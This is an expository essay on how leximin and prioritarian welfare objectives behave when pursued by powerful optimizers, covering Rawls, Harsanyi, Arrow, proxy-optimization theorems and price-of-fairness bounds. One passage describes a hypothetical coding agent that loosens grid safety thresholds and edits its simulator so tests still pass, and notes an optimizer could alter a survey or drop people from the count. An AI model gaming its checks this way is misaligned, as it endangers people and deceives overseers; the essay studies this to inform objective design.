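# How leximin and prioritarian objectives fail when a powerful optimizer pursues them

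## What leximin and prioritarian objectives are, and what a powerful optimizer adds

Leximin and prioritarianism are rules for ranking outcomes by how well people's lives go, and both favour people who are badly off. Leximin compares two outcomes by how well off the worst-off person is in each, and compares the second worst-off only if the worst-off are tied. Prioritarianism adds up everyone's well-being, but gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off. Philosophers and economists developed these rules as accounts of what makes one outcome better than another. Engineers now also use versions of them as objectives, which are scores for a system to maximise.

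An optimizer is any system that searches a set of options for the one that scores highest on an objective. Examples include a ministry working through a funding formula and the algorithm that trains a language model. Leximin and prioritarian objectives both have known flaws, and a more capable optimizer might make those flaws worse, leave them unchanged or make them matter less.

### The rules

Each rule starts from a well-being level, a number for how well a person's life goes. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, use lifetime well-being, which they take to include health, length of life, autonomy and good relationships as well as pleasure. Person $i$ has level $w_i(x)$ in outcome $x$, and every outcome has the same $N$ people.

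- Utilitarian: the score of $x$ is $w_1(x) + \dots + w_N(x)$.
- Maximin: the score of $x$ is $\min_i w_i(x)$, the lowest level, and nobody else counts.
- Leximin: sort the levels in each outcome from lowest to highest and compare the lowest. If they are equal, compare the second lowest, and so on up.
- Prioritarian: the score of $x$ is $g(w_1(x)) + \dots + g(w_N(x))$, where $g$ is strictly increasing and strictly concave, so that its curve keeps rising but flattens as it goes.

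Prioritarianism is therefore a whole family of rules, one for each choice of $g$. The most used choice is the Atkinson function,

$$g(w) = \frac{w^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma} \quad (\gamma > 0,\ \gamma \neq 1), \qquad g(w) = \log w \quad (\gamma = 1),$$

for positive levels of well-being. The parameter $\gamma$ sets how strong the priority is. A small gain to someone at level $w$ has weight $w^{-\gamma}$, so a person at half of another's level gets twice the weight at $\gamma = 1$ and four times the weight at $\gamma = 2$. With $\gamma = 0$ the formula turns back into the utilitarian sum.

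Three small distributions are enough to set the rules against each other.

| Outcome | Levels | Total | Lowest | Atkinson, γ = 1 | Atkinson, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 20, 70 | 94 | 4 | 8.63 | −0.314 |
| B | 10, 11, 60 | 81 | 10 | 8.79 | −0.208 |
| C | 10, 12, 12 | 34 | 10 | 7.27 | −0.267 |

The utilitarian order is A, B, C, and the leximin order is the reverse. Maximin ties B and C, ahead of A. The Atkinson order is B, A, C at $\gamma = 1$ and B, C, A at $\gamma = 2$, and it matches the leximin order once $\gamma$ reaches about 9. Leximin ranks C over B because the middle person has one more unit in C, even though the best-off person has 48 fewer.

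### Pigou-Dalton, separability and continuity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) uses three axioms to tell such rules apart. One of them, Pigou-Dalton, requires that a transfer from a better-off to a worse-off person improve the outcome, provided nothing is lost, the gap between the two shrinks and no one else is affected. Going from (10, 2, 25, 5) to (7, 5, 25, 5) is such a transfer. The utilitarian rule ranks the two outcomes equally because both total 42, so it fails the axiom, while leximin and prioritarian rules satisfy it.

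Separability means that people whose level is the same in both outcomes don't affect the ranking. A rule that adds three times the lowest level, twice the middle one, and the highest violates this. Able and Baker can have either 50 and 100 or 54 and 90. If a third person, Rick, is at 70 either way, the second option wins by 392 to 390. If Rick is at 10 either way, the first wins by 230 to 228. Rick might live far away, and it is hard to see why Rick's level should decide which option is better. Leximin and prioritarian rules avoid this problem, which is convenient for an optimizer because it can ignore everyone its choice doesn't affect.

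Continuity requires that small enough changes in people's levels never overturn a strict ranking. Leximin ranks (1, 9, 12, 15) above (1, 7, 50, 100), because the worst-off people tie at 1 and the second worst-off person has 9 rather than 7. If everyone in the first outcome loses $\varepsilon > 0$, its worst-off person drops to $1 - \varepsilon$ and the ranking flips, however small $\varepsilon$ is. Continuity is the only one of the three axioms that leximin fails. Prioritarian rules satisfy all three, and no other rule does so while also being impartial between people and counting every gain as good.

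Leximin's extremism, the absolute priority it gives to the worse off, is a different property from its failure of continuity. The encyclopedia illustrates the extremism with Darsh, who has the same serious chronic condition as everyone in some group and also gets tension headaches. A pill can either keep Darsh's headaches from getting slightly worse or cure the whole group of the condition. Leximin requires using the pill for Darsh's headaches, even if the group has thousands of members. Maximin gives the same result if Darsh is the worst-off person of all, yet maximin is continuous, because a small change in levels makes only a small change in the minimum. Conversely, the encyclopedia constructs a rule that fails continuity without giving anyone absolute priority.

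Leximin has two separate problems. No benefit to better-off people can outweigh a loss to the worst-off, and near a tie its ranking can depend on a difference too small to measure. The second problem is likely to come up in practice, because an optimizer that raises the lowest levels as far as they will go tends to leave several people at about the same level.

### What each rule must know

Leximin requires only that levels of wellbeing be comparable between people, so that someone can judge that Ann is worse off than Bo. Replacing every level by its cube, or applying any other increasing function that is the same for everyone, leaves the leximin ranking unchanged. A utilitarian sum requires comparable differences, such as Ann gaining more than Bo loses, but doesn't require knowing who is worse off. Prioritarian sums require both comparable levels and comparable differences.

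The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* points out that prioritarian sums of this power form, including Atkinson's, also require a fixed zero. A case made famous by the philosopher Derek Parfit shows why. A family can move to the city, where one child gets medical treatment and the children's levels are 20 and 10, or to the suburb, where the levels are 25 and 9. Utilitarianism favours the suburb and leximin favours the city. The Atkinson rule favours the suburb at $\gamma = 1$ and, narrowly, the city at $\gamma = 2$ (−0.1500 against −0.1511). Suppose we add 10 to all four levels, which only moves the zero of the scale. The order of the levels and the differences between them stay the same, but at $\gamma = 2$ the suburb now wins, by −0.0812 to −0.0833. Whoever sets up a prioritarian objective therefore has to decide what a life at zero is like, and that decision can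 change which option the objective favours.

Nobody can measure well-being levels directly. Matt, Shilov and Bolognani (2026), in *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment*, face this problem with rooftop solar panels, because grid operators sometimes have to limit how much power each household generates. They cannot measure what power is worth to a household, so they use a proxy such as kilowatts generated or exported, without assuming that a kilowatt is worth the same to everyone. They score each household by the share it achieves of the distance between a fallback level and the best it could have had with the grid to itself, and they maximize the lowest score. This amounts to maximin on rescaled numbers. They show that several existing schemes are the same rule with different reference points.

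The choice of reference point can change who counts as worst-off, even when the outcome is the same. Suppose one household could generate 10 kilowatts and uses 2, another could generate 5 and uses 4, and the operator limits their generation to 6 and 4. Measured from zero, the households get 60% and 80% of what they could generate, so the first is worst-off. Measured from their own demand, they get 50% and 0% of their possible exports, so the second is worst-off.

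Economists are still working on firmer foundations for comparing people's utilities. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) builds comparisons from people's preferences alone, and treats utilities as comparable when they share a common unit. The resulting numbers need not match what anybody feels. A utilitarian sum needs a common unit, but that unit alone does not determine who is worse off, and leximin cannot be applied without knowing that.

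### Why people propose such objectives for AI

Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish two problems in *Aligned with Whom*. Direct alignment is getting an AI system to pursue its operator's goals. Social alignment is getting it to pursue goals consistent with those of society, counting everyone the system affects. For social alignment, they turn to social welfare functions, which give each outcome a single score for society as a whole. Their examples are the utilitarian sum and maximin. Such functions appeal to developers because training an AI system already consists largely of maximizing a number, and a social welfare function supplies one.

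Korinek and Balwit offer this as an ideal benchmark but are wary of using it as a design. A formula over outcomes can leave out rights and duties. A bad welfare function does harm even if the people who impose it mean well. Because people disagree, society's preferences rank only some of the available choices.

Leximin is lexicographic, and Korinek and Balwit note that no utility function can represent lexicographic preferences. A designer who wants leximin over a continuous range of levels therefore cannot write it down as a reward. The designer can instead optimize in stages (raise the lowest level as far as possible, hold it there, then raise the next) or settle for something close, such as maximin or a prioritarian sum with a large $\gamma$.

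There is also some evidence that people would choose to have AI systems favour the worst-off. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies with 2,508 participants in total. The veil of ignorance is John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose principles for their society without knowing their own place in it. Each participant joined a group of four who harvested trees from unequal fields for a cash bonus, and chose a principle for an AI assistant to follow. Under one principle, the assistant would collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping whoever had the rich fields. Under the other, it would help the most disadvantaged. Some participants chose before they learned which field was theirs, and others afterwards. The paper calls the second principle "prioritarian", though its methods section describes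 it as maximizing the minimum outcome, which is maximin.

In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 9.3 times as high behind the veil. In the next three, they were between 2.2 and 4.5 times as high. The fifth study replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" and found no significant effect. Fairness seems to have driven the choices much more than caution. In the first study, mentioning fairness when explaining a choice accounted for 51% of the variation behind the veil, while attitude to risk accounted for 6.5%. In the second study, Weidinger and colleagues moved people to a new field where keeping their old principle would cost them money. Among those who had chosen to help the worst-off, 66% of the veil group kept that principle, compared with 30% of the others.

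This is decent evidence that people like the idea of an assistant that helps the worst-off first, when the only alternative is one that ignores distribution. It is weak evidence for maximin as an objective for a powerful system. Participants could choose only between two principles, not a mixture such as a guaranteed floor plus maximization above it. The harvest bonus in the basic game was at most £1.50. Most importantly, the assistant could only add trees to people's harvests. It could not take every tree from the rich fields to give the poorest player one more, so participants never faced the kind of trade-off that makes maximin hard to accept.

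### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Because well-being is hard to measure, an optimizer works on a proxy, such as reported satisfaction, income, kilowatts, or a score from a model trained on people's ratings. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once somebody makes it a target. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a version of this for objectives that leave out something people value.

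In their model the world has $L$ attributes, and people want more of every one. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute requires less of another. The designer gives an AI system a proxy that covers only some of the attributes. If the optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it a little, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the optimization would not yet have converged.

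That need not be a disaster, since the floor might be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem shows that it is a disaster under two conditions. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad, and the second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall very low. Under these conditions, for any level of true utility, a low enough floor guarantees that the optimizer ends up below that level.

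Their example is a content feed with four attributes (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being) whose squares may sum to at most 100. Total utility is the sum of the four attributes, so it is 20 when each is 5. Suppose a system starts there and maximizes a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement. The proxy rises from 10 to about 14.1, but the other two attributes fall to their floor of zero, so total utility falls from 20 to about 14.1.

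The theorem covers any continuous proxy that increases with every attribute it includes, so it applies to a prioritarian sum over measured attributes. Concave weights across people do not protect an attribute that the sum omits. The theorem does not cover leximin, which is not continuous, but the exchange central to the proof still works. Leximin ranks any measured gain as an improvement so long as nobody's measured level falls, so an optimizer pursuing it will also sacrifice unmeasured attributes for measured gains.

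Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe ways to avoid this problem. The system might leave the unmentioned attributes unchanged, although this is difficult when nobody has a list of them. Or people might keep revising the proxy as the world changes, which helps if the system neither wastes resources nor moves too fast for them to keep up.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give conditions under which pursuing a fixed objective defined over outcomes leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough, while an agent that acts at random is safe. Designers can patch any particular failure once they know of it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance. An objective that was safe at full capability would have to contain an impractical amount of information about what people want. They also prove a result they call Goldilocks'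 Law, which states that even with very little such information, some proxy optimized to a limited degree does better than having no informed agent at all.

The pessimistic half rests on a strong assumption, so it may not fully apply in practice. The basic theorem treats the values of outcomes as independent, so learning one gives no information about the others. An extension allows perfect generalization within clusters of outcomes and none between them. Real preferences are surely more regular than that, so the true information requirement may be much lower.

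### How capability worsens or eases the flaws

A more capable optimizer could worsen a flaw in a leximin or prioritarian objective by choosing from more options, affecting more people, exploiting measurement errors through harder search, and controlling who exists or what the measure records. It could also help by measuring more accurately and by finding new options that remove the conflict between the worst-off and everyone else.

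The option set is all the actions or policies that the optimizer can find and carry out. Enlarging it can add an outcome that is minutely better for the worst-off and ruinous for the rest, which a weaker optimizer would never have found, but it does not change how leximin ranks any two outcomes. A committed defender of leximin will answer that the rule is working as intended, and by leximin's own standard a larger option set never leads to a worse outcome. The objection to choosing such outcomes comes from people who accept leximin's rankings in ordinary cases but reject them in extreme ones.

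Under leximin, no number of losses to people who remain better off can outweigh a benefit to the worst-off person, so the total loss can grow without limit as more people are affected. A prioritarian objective adds up the losses, so enough of them can outweigh the benefit. With $\gamma = 2$, one person at level 1 and everyone else at level 10, a small gain to the worst-off person weighs a hundred times as much as an equal loss to anyone else, so 101 such losses outweigh it. A larger population is also more likely to contain someone whose level the optimizer can raise only slightly, and only by using enormous resources.

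Measurement errors do more damage when an optimizer searches more widely. Suppose everyone is actually at level 50, and the measure has random errors with a standard deviation of 5. The lowest reading will average around 42 among ten people and around 34 among a thousand. An optimizer that scans the thousand for the worst-off person finds the person whose reading is furthest below the true level. The same problem arises when it compares policies, since the policy with the best measured minimum is disproportionately likely to be one whose errors make that minimum look too high.

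An optimizer that controls the measure can create new errors in it as well as exploit existing ones. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is scored on the number of outages and on periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. An optimizer scored on the lowest well-being in a population could likewise rewrite the survey or change the population. If the levels are (2, 10, 10) and the first person is dropped from the count, the minimum rises from 2 to 10 although nobody is better off.

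Better measurement reduces the errors. With a standard deviation of 1 instead of 5, the lowest reading among the thousand people is about 47, and far less attention goes to hardship that doesn't exist. But even with precise data on how many kilowatts two households export, we would still have to decide whether to count from zero or from their own demand, and where zero belongs on a scale of lives.

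New options can remove the conflict. A second pill would cure the group and spare Darsh the headaches. Similarly, suppose we add to outcomes A, B and C an outcome D with levels (12, 20, 75). D is at least as good as each of them at every position from worst-off to best-off, so all the rules now rank it first. But an optimizer capable enough to find D may go on searching. If it then finds E, with levels (12.1, 13, 13), the utilitarian rule and the Atkinson rule at $\gamma = 1$ still rank D first, while leximin ranks E first, even though the two better-off people lose a total of 69 units and the worst-off gains only a tenth of a unit.

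## Rawls's difference principle: a small gain for one person against large losses for the rest

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls argued that a just society arranges its inequalities to benefit its least advantaged members. Economists soon objected to trades like the one between D and E, in which a tenth of a unit for one person outweighs 69 units for two others, and several of the standard examples against leximin come from reviews of the book. Rawls replied that real societies never face such trades. His reply depends on there being few options, but a more powerful optimizer has more options to choose from, and these may include such trades.

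### The principle and its lexical version

Under Rawls's difference principle, better prospects for people at the top are just only if they belong to a scheme that improves the prospects of people at the bottom (Rawls 1999, *A Theory of Justice*, revised edition). For example, paying entrepreneurs more than unskilled workers is just if the higher pay leads to investment that raises the workers' wages, but unjust if cutting it would leave the workers better off.

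Rawls applies the principle to what he calls the basic structure, a society's main political and economic institutions. He uses it to compare the life prospects of typical members of each social group, not those of particular individuals. Equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity take priority over the principle, so a society may not give up liberties in exchange for higher incomes.

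Rawls measures prospects with an index of primary goods, which include liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. His reason in *A Theory of Justice* is that people behind the veil of ignorance do not know what they will want from life, but can assume that more of these goods will help them get it. The difference principle also needs little information, which makes it easier to apply. Somebody has to identify the least advantaged group and work out what would be best for it, but nobody has to compare that group's gain with other people's losses. The size of those losses therefore never affects the result.

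In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen turned maximin into leximin by adding the tie-breaks. Under maximin alone, a policy that helps everyone except the worst-off group counts as no improvement. Rawls cites Sen for the tie-breaks and calls the resulting rule the lexical difference principle.

Rawls doubted that anyone would need the lexical version. He thought that if the better-off stand to gain a lot, there will surely be some way to benefit the worst-off too. He also disliked the name "maximin" for his principle, and in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (Rawls, 1974) he stressed that it is very different from the rule of the same name for choosing under uncertainty.

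### Counterexamples from medicine and education

The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi gave some of the best-known counterexamples in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). In one, two patients have pneumonia and will die without an antibiotic, but their doctor has only enough for one of them. One patient is otherwise healthy. The other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. According to Harsanyi, the doctor should treat the cancer patient under the difference principle, because that patient is less fortunate, whereas common sense supports treating the patient who could recover.

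This example is weaker than it looks, because whoever goes without the drug dies. Suppose both patients have reached a lifetime well-being level of 40, and the drug would raise either the healthy patient to 80 or the cancer patient to 40.5. The untreated patient stays at 40, so the lowest level is the same either way. Leximin then ranks the options by the second-lowest level, which favors treating the healthy patient.

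Suppose instead that the cancer patient's life has gone slightly worse so far, so that they are at 39, and the drug would add half a unit. Under leximin, that gain now justifies a loss of 40 units to the healthy patient.

Harsanyi's education example avoids this complication. A society has spare resources that it can spend on only one of two people. One has exceptional mathematical talent and a strong desire to study higher mathematics. The other has a severe intellectual disability, and training would bring only slight improvements, such as learning to tie shoelaces. Harsanyi assumes that the disabled person is the worse off of the two. Suppose the disabled person starts at level 10 and the mathematician at 60. The mathematics course might raise the mathematician to 80, while the training might raise the disabled person to 10.1. Leximin chooses the training. Harsanyi then imagines a very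 expensive treatment that would help the disabled person very slightly. Society could fund it only by denying many brilliant students a higher education. The difference principle requires the treatment however many students lose out.

Harsanyi reads Rawls as accepting such implications because they follow from Kant's principle that we should treat people as ends and not only as means. On this view, giving priority to whoever would benefit most treats the other person as a mere means to a larger total. Harsanyi answers that refusing someone a resource they had no prior claim to does not use them as a means. If it did, refusing the students their education for the sake of a trivial benefit would be a worse example of using people. This seems right as a reply to the Kantian argument, though people can have other reasons for giving priority to the worst-off.

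Two years earlier, in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1973), the economist Kenneth Arrow considered medical procedures that keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, and cost so much that they reduce the rest of the population to poverty. Maximin apparently requires a society to adopt them.

### Why no exchange rate is too high

Rawls gives a series of choices that shows how extreme this trade-off can be. He presents it as a problem for the maximin rule under uncertainty and says that the objection to his own principle is analogous. We can read his numbers as the levels of two people. One option gives them 0 and $n$, and the other gives them $1/n$ and 1, where $n$ can be any positive whole number.

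| n | Leximin rejects | Leximin chooses | Gain to the worse-off | Loss to the better-off | Loss per unit gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0, 2 | 0.5, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 0, 10 | 0.1, 1 | 0.1 | 9 | 90 |
| 100 | 0, 100 | 0.01, 1 | 0.01 | 99 | 9,900 |
| 1,000 | 0, 1,000 | 0.001, 1 | 0.001 | 999 | 999,000 |

The loss per unit gained is $n(n-1)$, which has no upper limit. Many people would accept the trade at $n = 2$ and refuse it well before $n = 1{,}000$, but leximin favors it at every $n$.

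The number of losers makes no difference either. Suppose one of Arrow's procedures raises a patient from 2 to 3 and lowers everyone else from 60 to 4. The total loss is 56 units if there is one other person and 56 million if there are a million. Leximin favors the procedure in both cases. It would reject the procedure only if someone else fell to 2 or below.

### Rawls's reply about institutions

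In his 1974 paper, Rawls replied that "Maximin is a macro not a micro principle", not meant for small-scale questions such as how a doctor should treat patients or a university its students. Harsanyi quotes this reply in a postscript and calls it "singularly inept". He argues that the examples are easy to scale up. A country has to decide whether its health system gives priority to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, and that decision affects hundreds of thousands of people. Harsanyi also asks how many people must be involved before one set of moral principles gives way to another.

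Rawls restricted the principle by the kind of option it judges, not by the number of people affected, so scaling up the examples doesn't get around his restriction. The options he had in mind were whole economic systems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position*, Rawls thought that a property-owning democracy or liberal socialism was most likely to satisfy the principle, and he ruled out laissez-faire capitalism, a command economy and the capitalist welfare state. These options don't include a plan to spend a nation's income on one patient.

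Rawls also avoids some of the examples because his index of primary goods leaves out health. Terminal cancer does not by itself reduce anyone's liberties or income, so a rich cancer patient is not among the least advantaged on that index. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about omitted attributes suggests that an optimizer maximizing the index would have reason to sacrifice health wherever that freed resources for income.

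An engineer who uses leximin as an objective for a system that sets individual benefits or treatments has dropped Rawls's restriction, and so cannot use this reply. Harsanyi's small-scale examples then apply directly.

### Rawls's reply about linked prospects

Rawls gave a more general reply in section 26 of *A Theory of Justice*. He considers the objection that it seems extraordinary for the justice of giving the better-off another billion dollars to depend on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny. He replies, in part, that he did not mean the principle to cover "such abstract possibilities". He argues that a society does not hand out arbitrary amounts of some good to given individuals, and that no one can move prospects between people in every possible combination. He writes of these possibilities that, in real cases, "the feasible set is so restricted that they are excluded."

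The restrictions come from other parts of Rawls's theory. Under equal liberty and fair opportunity, the better-off receive more only where this covers training costs or gives a useful incentive. As more people acquire education and talent, competition narrows the gaps. Rawls claims that inequalities will be much smaller than the ones people have often tolerated, though not that they will be small.

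Rawls also describes two ways in which people's prospects may be linked. Under chain connection, any advantage that raises the lowest group also raises every group in between, so whatever helps unskilled workers by way of entrepreneurs helps semi-skilled workers too. Under close-knitness, no group's prospects can change without changing every other group's. Rawls thinks chain connection often holds in a just society, but he says the difference principle does not depend on either condition. Where they fail, he says, the better-off should not have a veto over benefits to the worst-off. The conditions are therefore reasons to expect extreme trades to be rare, but they do not give anyone grounds to refuse one.

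Arrow objects that people's prospects are not in fact linked as Rawls assumes. A government can cut both income tax for the rich and welfare payments for the poor, which helps the rich at the expense of the poor. Even with perfect equality of opportunity, inheritance and luck would leave some people ahead, and their interests would then diverge from those of the rest. Arrow adds that if everyone's prospects did rise and fall together, maximin and the utilitarian sum would lead to the same policies. So the more Rawls relies on linked prospects to avoid extreme results, the less his principle differs in practice from utilitarianism.

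There is also a mathematical difficulty with treating extreme exchange rates as abstract. Rawls draws a curve with the prospects of the best-off group along the horizontal axis and those of the worst-off group up the vertical axis. The curve rises while incentives help everyone and then falls, and the difference principle selects its peak. Close-knitness rules out flat stretches, but any smooth curve is nearly flat around its peak. Suppose the best-off group is at $x$, and for $x$ from 50 to 70 the worst-off group is at

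$$20 - \frac{(x-50)^2}{40}.$$

Going from $x = 70$ to $x = 50$ takes 20 units from the best-off group and gives the worst-off group 10, a trade many people would accept. But the last unit taken, from 51 to 50, gives the worst-off group only 0.025, a loss-to-gain ratio of 40 to 1. For the last tenth of a unit, the ratio is 400 to 1.

Extreme rates therefore occur in ordinary problems, though here they apply only to small amounts. They do serious damage when the nearly flat stretch is long. A government with rough estimates would not notice a difference of 0.025 and might stop anywhere near the peak, but an optimizer with precise estimates will continue to the peak itself.

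Rawls later defended stopping at the peak by appealing to reciprocity. If society starts from equality and moves along the curve, everyone gains until the peak, and after it the better-off gain only at the expense of the worse-off. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, argues that this defense depends on considering the points in an arbitrary order. Each point stands for a different tax rate, and nothing requires society to consider high rates before low ones. The point with the highest average income can also leave everyone better off than equality would, so reciprocity in that sense does not single out the peak. Otsuka instead defends the principle by comparing how particular people fare with how they could have fared. The objection matters here because an optimizer typically compares whole policies and has no reason to start at equality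 and move along the curve.

### What happens when the option set grows

Rawls acknowledged how much his argument depends on limits on what is possible. He says that a problem of choice is well defined only if natural laws and other constraints restrict the alternatives. Looking for principles that hold in all possible worlds means asking what an omnipotent deity would choose, which he calls the ethics of creation. An optimizer that can tailor taxes, services and medical care to each person is not omnipotent, but it comes much closer to being able to distribute goods in every combination than any institution Rawls had in mind.

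Rawls criticizes utilitarians for relying too heavily on the same kind of defence. They say that slavery would not produce the most happiness in practice. Rawls answers that such calculations are uncertain and that writing liberty into the principles directly is safer. He also prefers a conception of justice that people behind the veil of ignorance can choose without elaborate calculations over a vast array of theoretical possibilities. By the same reasoning, anyone who finds Arrow's outcome unacceptable should build a limit into the objective rather than trust that the optimizer will never find that outcome.

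A simple model shows how greater capability can make the outcome worse. Suppose spending $s$ units on a patient raises the patient's level from 0 to $10 - 10/(1+s)$, and the money comes equally from 1,000 other people, each at 80. The first 99 units bring the patient to 9.9 and lower each of the others by about a tenth of a unit. A hospital that knows of no further treatment stops there. An optimizer that can always find another slight improvement keeps going until the others have fallen almost to 10. It spends nearly 70,000 more units to raise the patient by less than a tenth of a unit.

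The best counterargument is that having more options may add one that is better for everyone. In the education example, leximin chose (10.1, 60) over (10, 80). Suppose the optimizer could also teach the mathematician and then take two units from the mathematician to raise the disabled person by 0.2. Leximin ranks the result, (10.2, 78), above both other options. In the original choice, the mathematician loses 20 units so that the disabled person can gain 0.1, so even an extremely wasteful transfer does better if more than one unit in 200 reaches the disabled person.

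The same holds for Rawls's series of choices. At $n = 1{,}000$, a transfer would beat the trade if about one part in a million of what the better-off person gives up reached the worse-off person. The more extreme the trade, the easier it is for a transfer to beat it. This gives Rawls's remark about the lexical version a firmer basis than he gave it, and implies that a more capable optimizer would avoid the worst trades in most cases.

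A better optimizer does not solve the problem when the worst-off person can hardly benefit from anything. In the hospital model, the optimizer already uses the best transfer available, and each further transfer helps the patient less. A better optimizer might find a way to raise the patient to 30 with little loss to others, which everyone would welcome. But leximin gives no reason to stop at 30 while the patient is still the worst-off and can still gain, so the optimizer would then try to reach 30.1. New options postpone the stage at which small gains for the patient require large losses for others. They prevent it only if the patient catches up with somebody else or reaches a level that nothing can improve. In a population of millions, somebody will probably be in the patient's position.

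### The price of max-min fairness

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis worked out how much total utility a fair allocation can cost in *The Price of Fairness* (2011). They define the price of fairness as the share of the highest possible total that is lost by choosing the fair allocation instead. For max-min fairness among $n$ parties, the price is at most

$$1 - \frac{4n}{(n+1)^2}.$$

The formula assumes that utilities start from zero and that every party could reach the same maximum utility if the allocation favoured that party alone. It also assumes that the set of achievable results is bounded, includes its boundary and is convex (any mixture of two achievable results is also achievable).

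*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) confirms that, for every $n$, some allocation problem reaches this bound. It also gives exact bounds for proportional fairness, which maximizes the sum of log utilities and is therefore the Atkinson rule with $\gamma = 1$.

| Parties | Largest loss, max-min | Largest loss, sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 66.9% | 46.7% |
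| 100 | 96.1% | 81.0% |

We can check the max-min figure for ten parties with an example. Ten people share one unit of a resource. Five of them need a tenth of a unit each to reach their maximum benefit of 1, and the other five need a whole unit each. Smaller amounts give proportionally smaller benefits. We get the highest total, 5.5, by giving the five efficient users all they can use and the remaining half unit to one of the others. Max-min fairness gives everyone a benefit of 2/11, for a total of about 1.82, which is 66.9% less. For any even number $n$ of people, where half need $1/n$ of a unit each and half need a whole unit each, the two totals are $(n+1)/2$ and $2n/(n+1)$, and their ratio gives the formula.

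These are worst cases, and actual losses can be much lower. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* cites Dickerson and colleagues (2014), who found a small price of fairness in the standard model of kidney exchange. But the bound does not cover Harsanyi's education example, because he stipulates that society cannot divide the resources, so the set of options is not convex.

The bound also changes when some parties could gain far more than others. Suppose two people share a resource that could raise one to 1,000 or the other to 1, or be split between them. Equalizing their levels leaves both just below 1 and loses 99.8% of the possible total. Both papers avoid this by equalizing the fraction of each party's own maximum, much as Matt and colleagues do for solar panels. Each person then gets half of their maximum, and the loss is about 50%. Even on this measure, the worst-case loss is greatest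 when one party could gain a great deal and all the others very little.

If the number of parties is fixed and their maximum benefits are equal, a larger option set cannot push the price of fairness above the bound as long as the set stays convex. But the bound rises if the optimizer's choices affect more people, or if it finds a way to benefit one person far more than anyone else. A higher price of fairness doesn't necessarily mean that anyone is worse off. If new options double the fair total from 20 to 40 and raise the highest possible total from 25 to 100, the price of fairness rises from 20% to 60%.

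## Prioritarian weights: how mild priority at small stakes becomes extreme at large stakes

Prioritarians want to avoid leximin's absolute priority for the worst-off, so they let a large enough gain to a better-off person outweigh a loss to someone worse off. How large the gain must be depends on the transformation $g$. Parfit thought we must "simply use our judgement" to choose $g$.

The natural way to choose a prioritarian weighting function is to think about modest trades and pick a function that fits. But in *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution*, Nebel and Stefánsson (2022) proved that a function can give the worse off what seems like mild priority when little is at stake and nearly absolute priority when a lot is.

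### The calibration theorem

Suppose Ann and Bob are both at level $w$, and a policy would lower Ann by 0.9 units and raise Bob by 1. Nebel and Stefánsson suggest thinking of one unit as a year of very happy life. The policy would raise the total by only 0.1 units, and they find it reasonable to refuse the policy for the sake of Ann, who would end up worse off.

Suppose a prioritarian refuses this trade at every level $w$. The theorem implies that they must also refuse a loss of 8 to Ann in exchange for any gain to Bob, however large. The same is true in a population of any size if half the people would lose 8 and the other half would gain. It holds even when the starting level is so high that a life 8 units lower is still excellent.

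The theorem applies to any rule that adds up $g(w)$ for an increasing $g$ that never gets steeper. This includes views on which priority stops once people have enough. Utilitarianism also has this form, but it avoids the problem because it counts every trade that raises the total as an improvement. Nebel and Stefánsson adapted the argument from the economist Matthew Rabin, who showed in 2000 that under expected utility theory, turning down small bets can commit a person to turning down extremely favorable large ones.

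The proof is simplest for someone who, at every level, refuses to let one person lose 0.5 so that another can gain 1. Suppose two people are at level 100.

1. Refusing the trade at 100 means that $g(100) + g(100) > g(99.5) + g(101)$. So the unit from 100 to 101 adds less value than the half unit from 99.5 to 100. Call the value of that half unit $D$.
2. Refusing the trade at 101 means that the unit from 101 to 102 adds less than the half unit from 100.5 to 101.
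3. Since $g$ never gets steeper, the half unit from 100.5 to 101 adds at most half as much as the whole unit from 100 to 101. The unit from 101 to 102 therefore adds less than $D/2$.
4. The same reasoning gives less than $D/4$ for the next unit, then less than $D/8$, and so on. All possible gains above 100 together add less than $D + D/2 + D/4 + \dots = 2D$.
5. The half unit from 99 to 99.5 is worth at least $D$, again because $g$ never gets steeper. A fall from 100 to 99 therefore costs at least $2D$, which is more than any gain can add.

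So a loss of 1 outweighs every possible gain. The value of each extra unit falls so fast that the unit from 149 to 150 adds less than one 500-trillionth of what the unit from 100 to 101 adds. For someone who refuses a loss of 0.9, each unit adds less than nine-tenths as much as the one below it. If $D$ now stands for the value of the first 0.9 lost, all possible gains add up to less than $10D$, while a loss of 8 removes more than $13D$.

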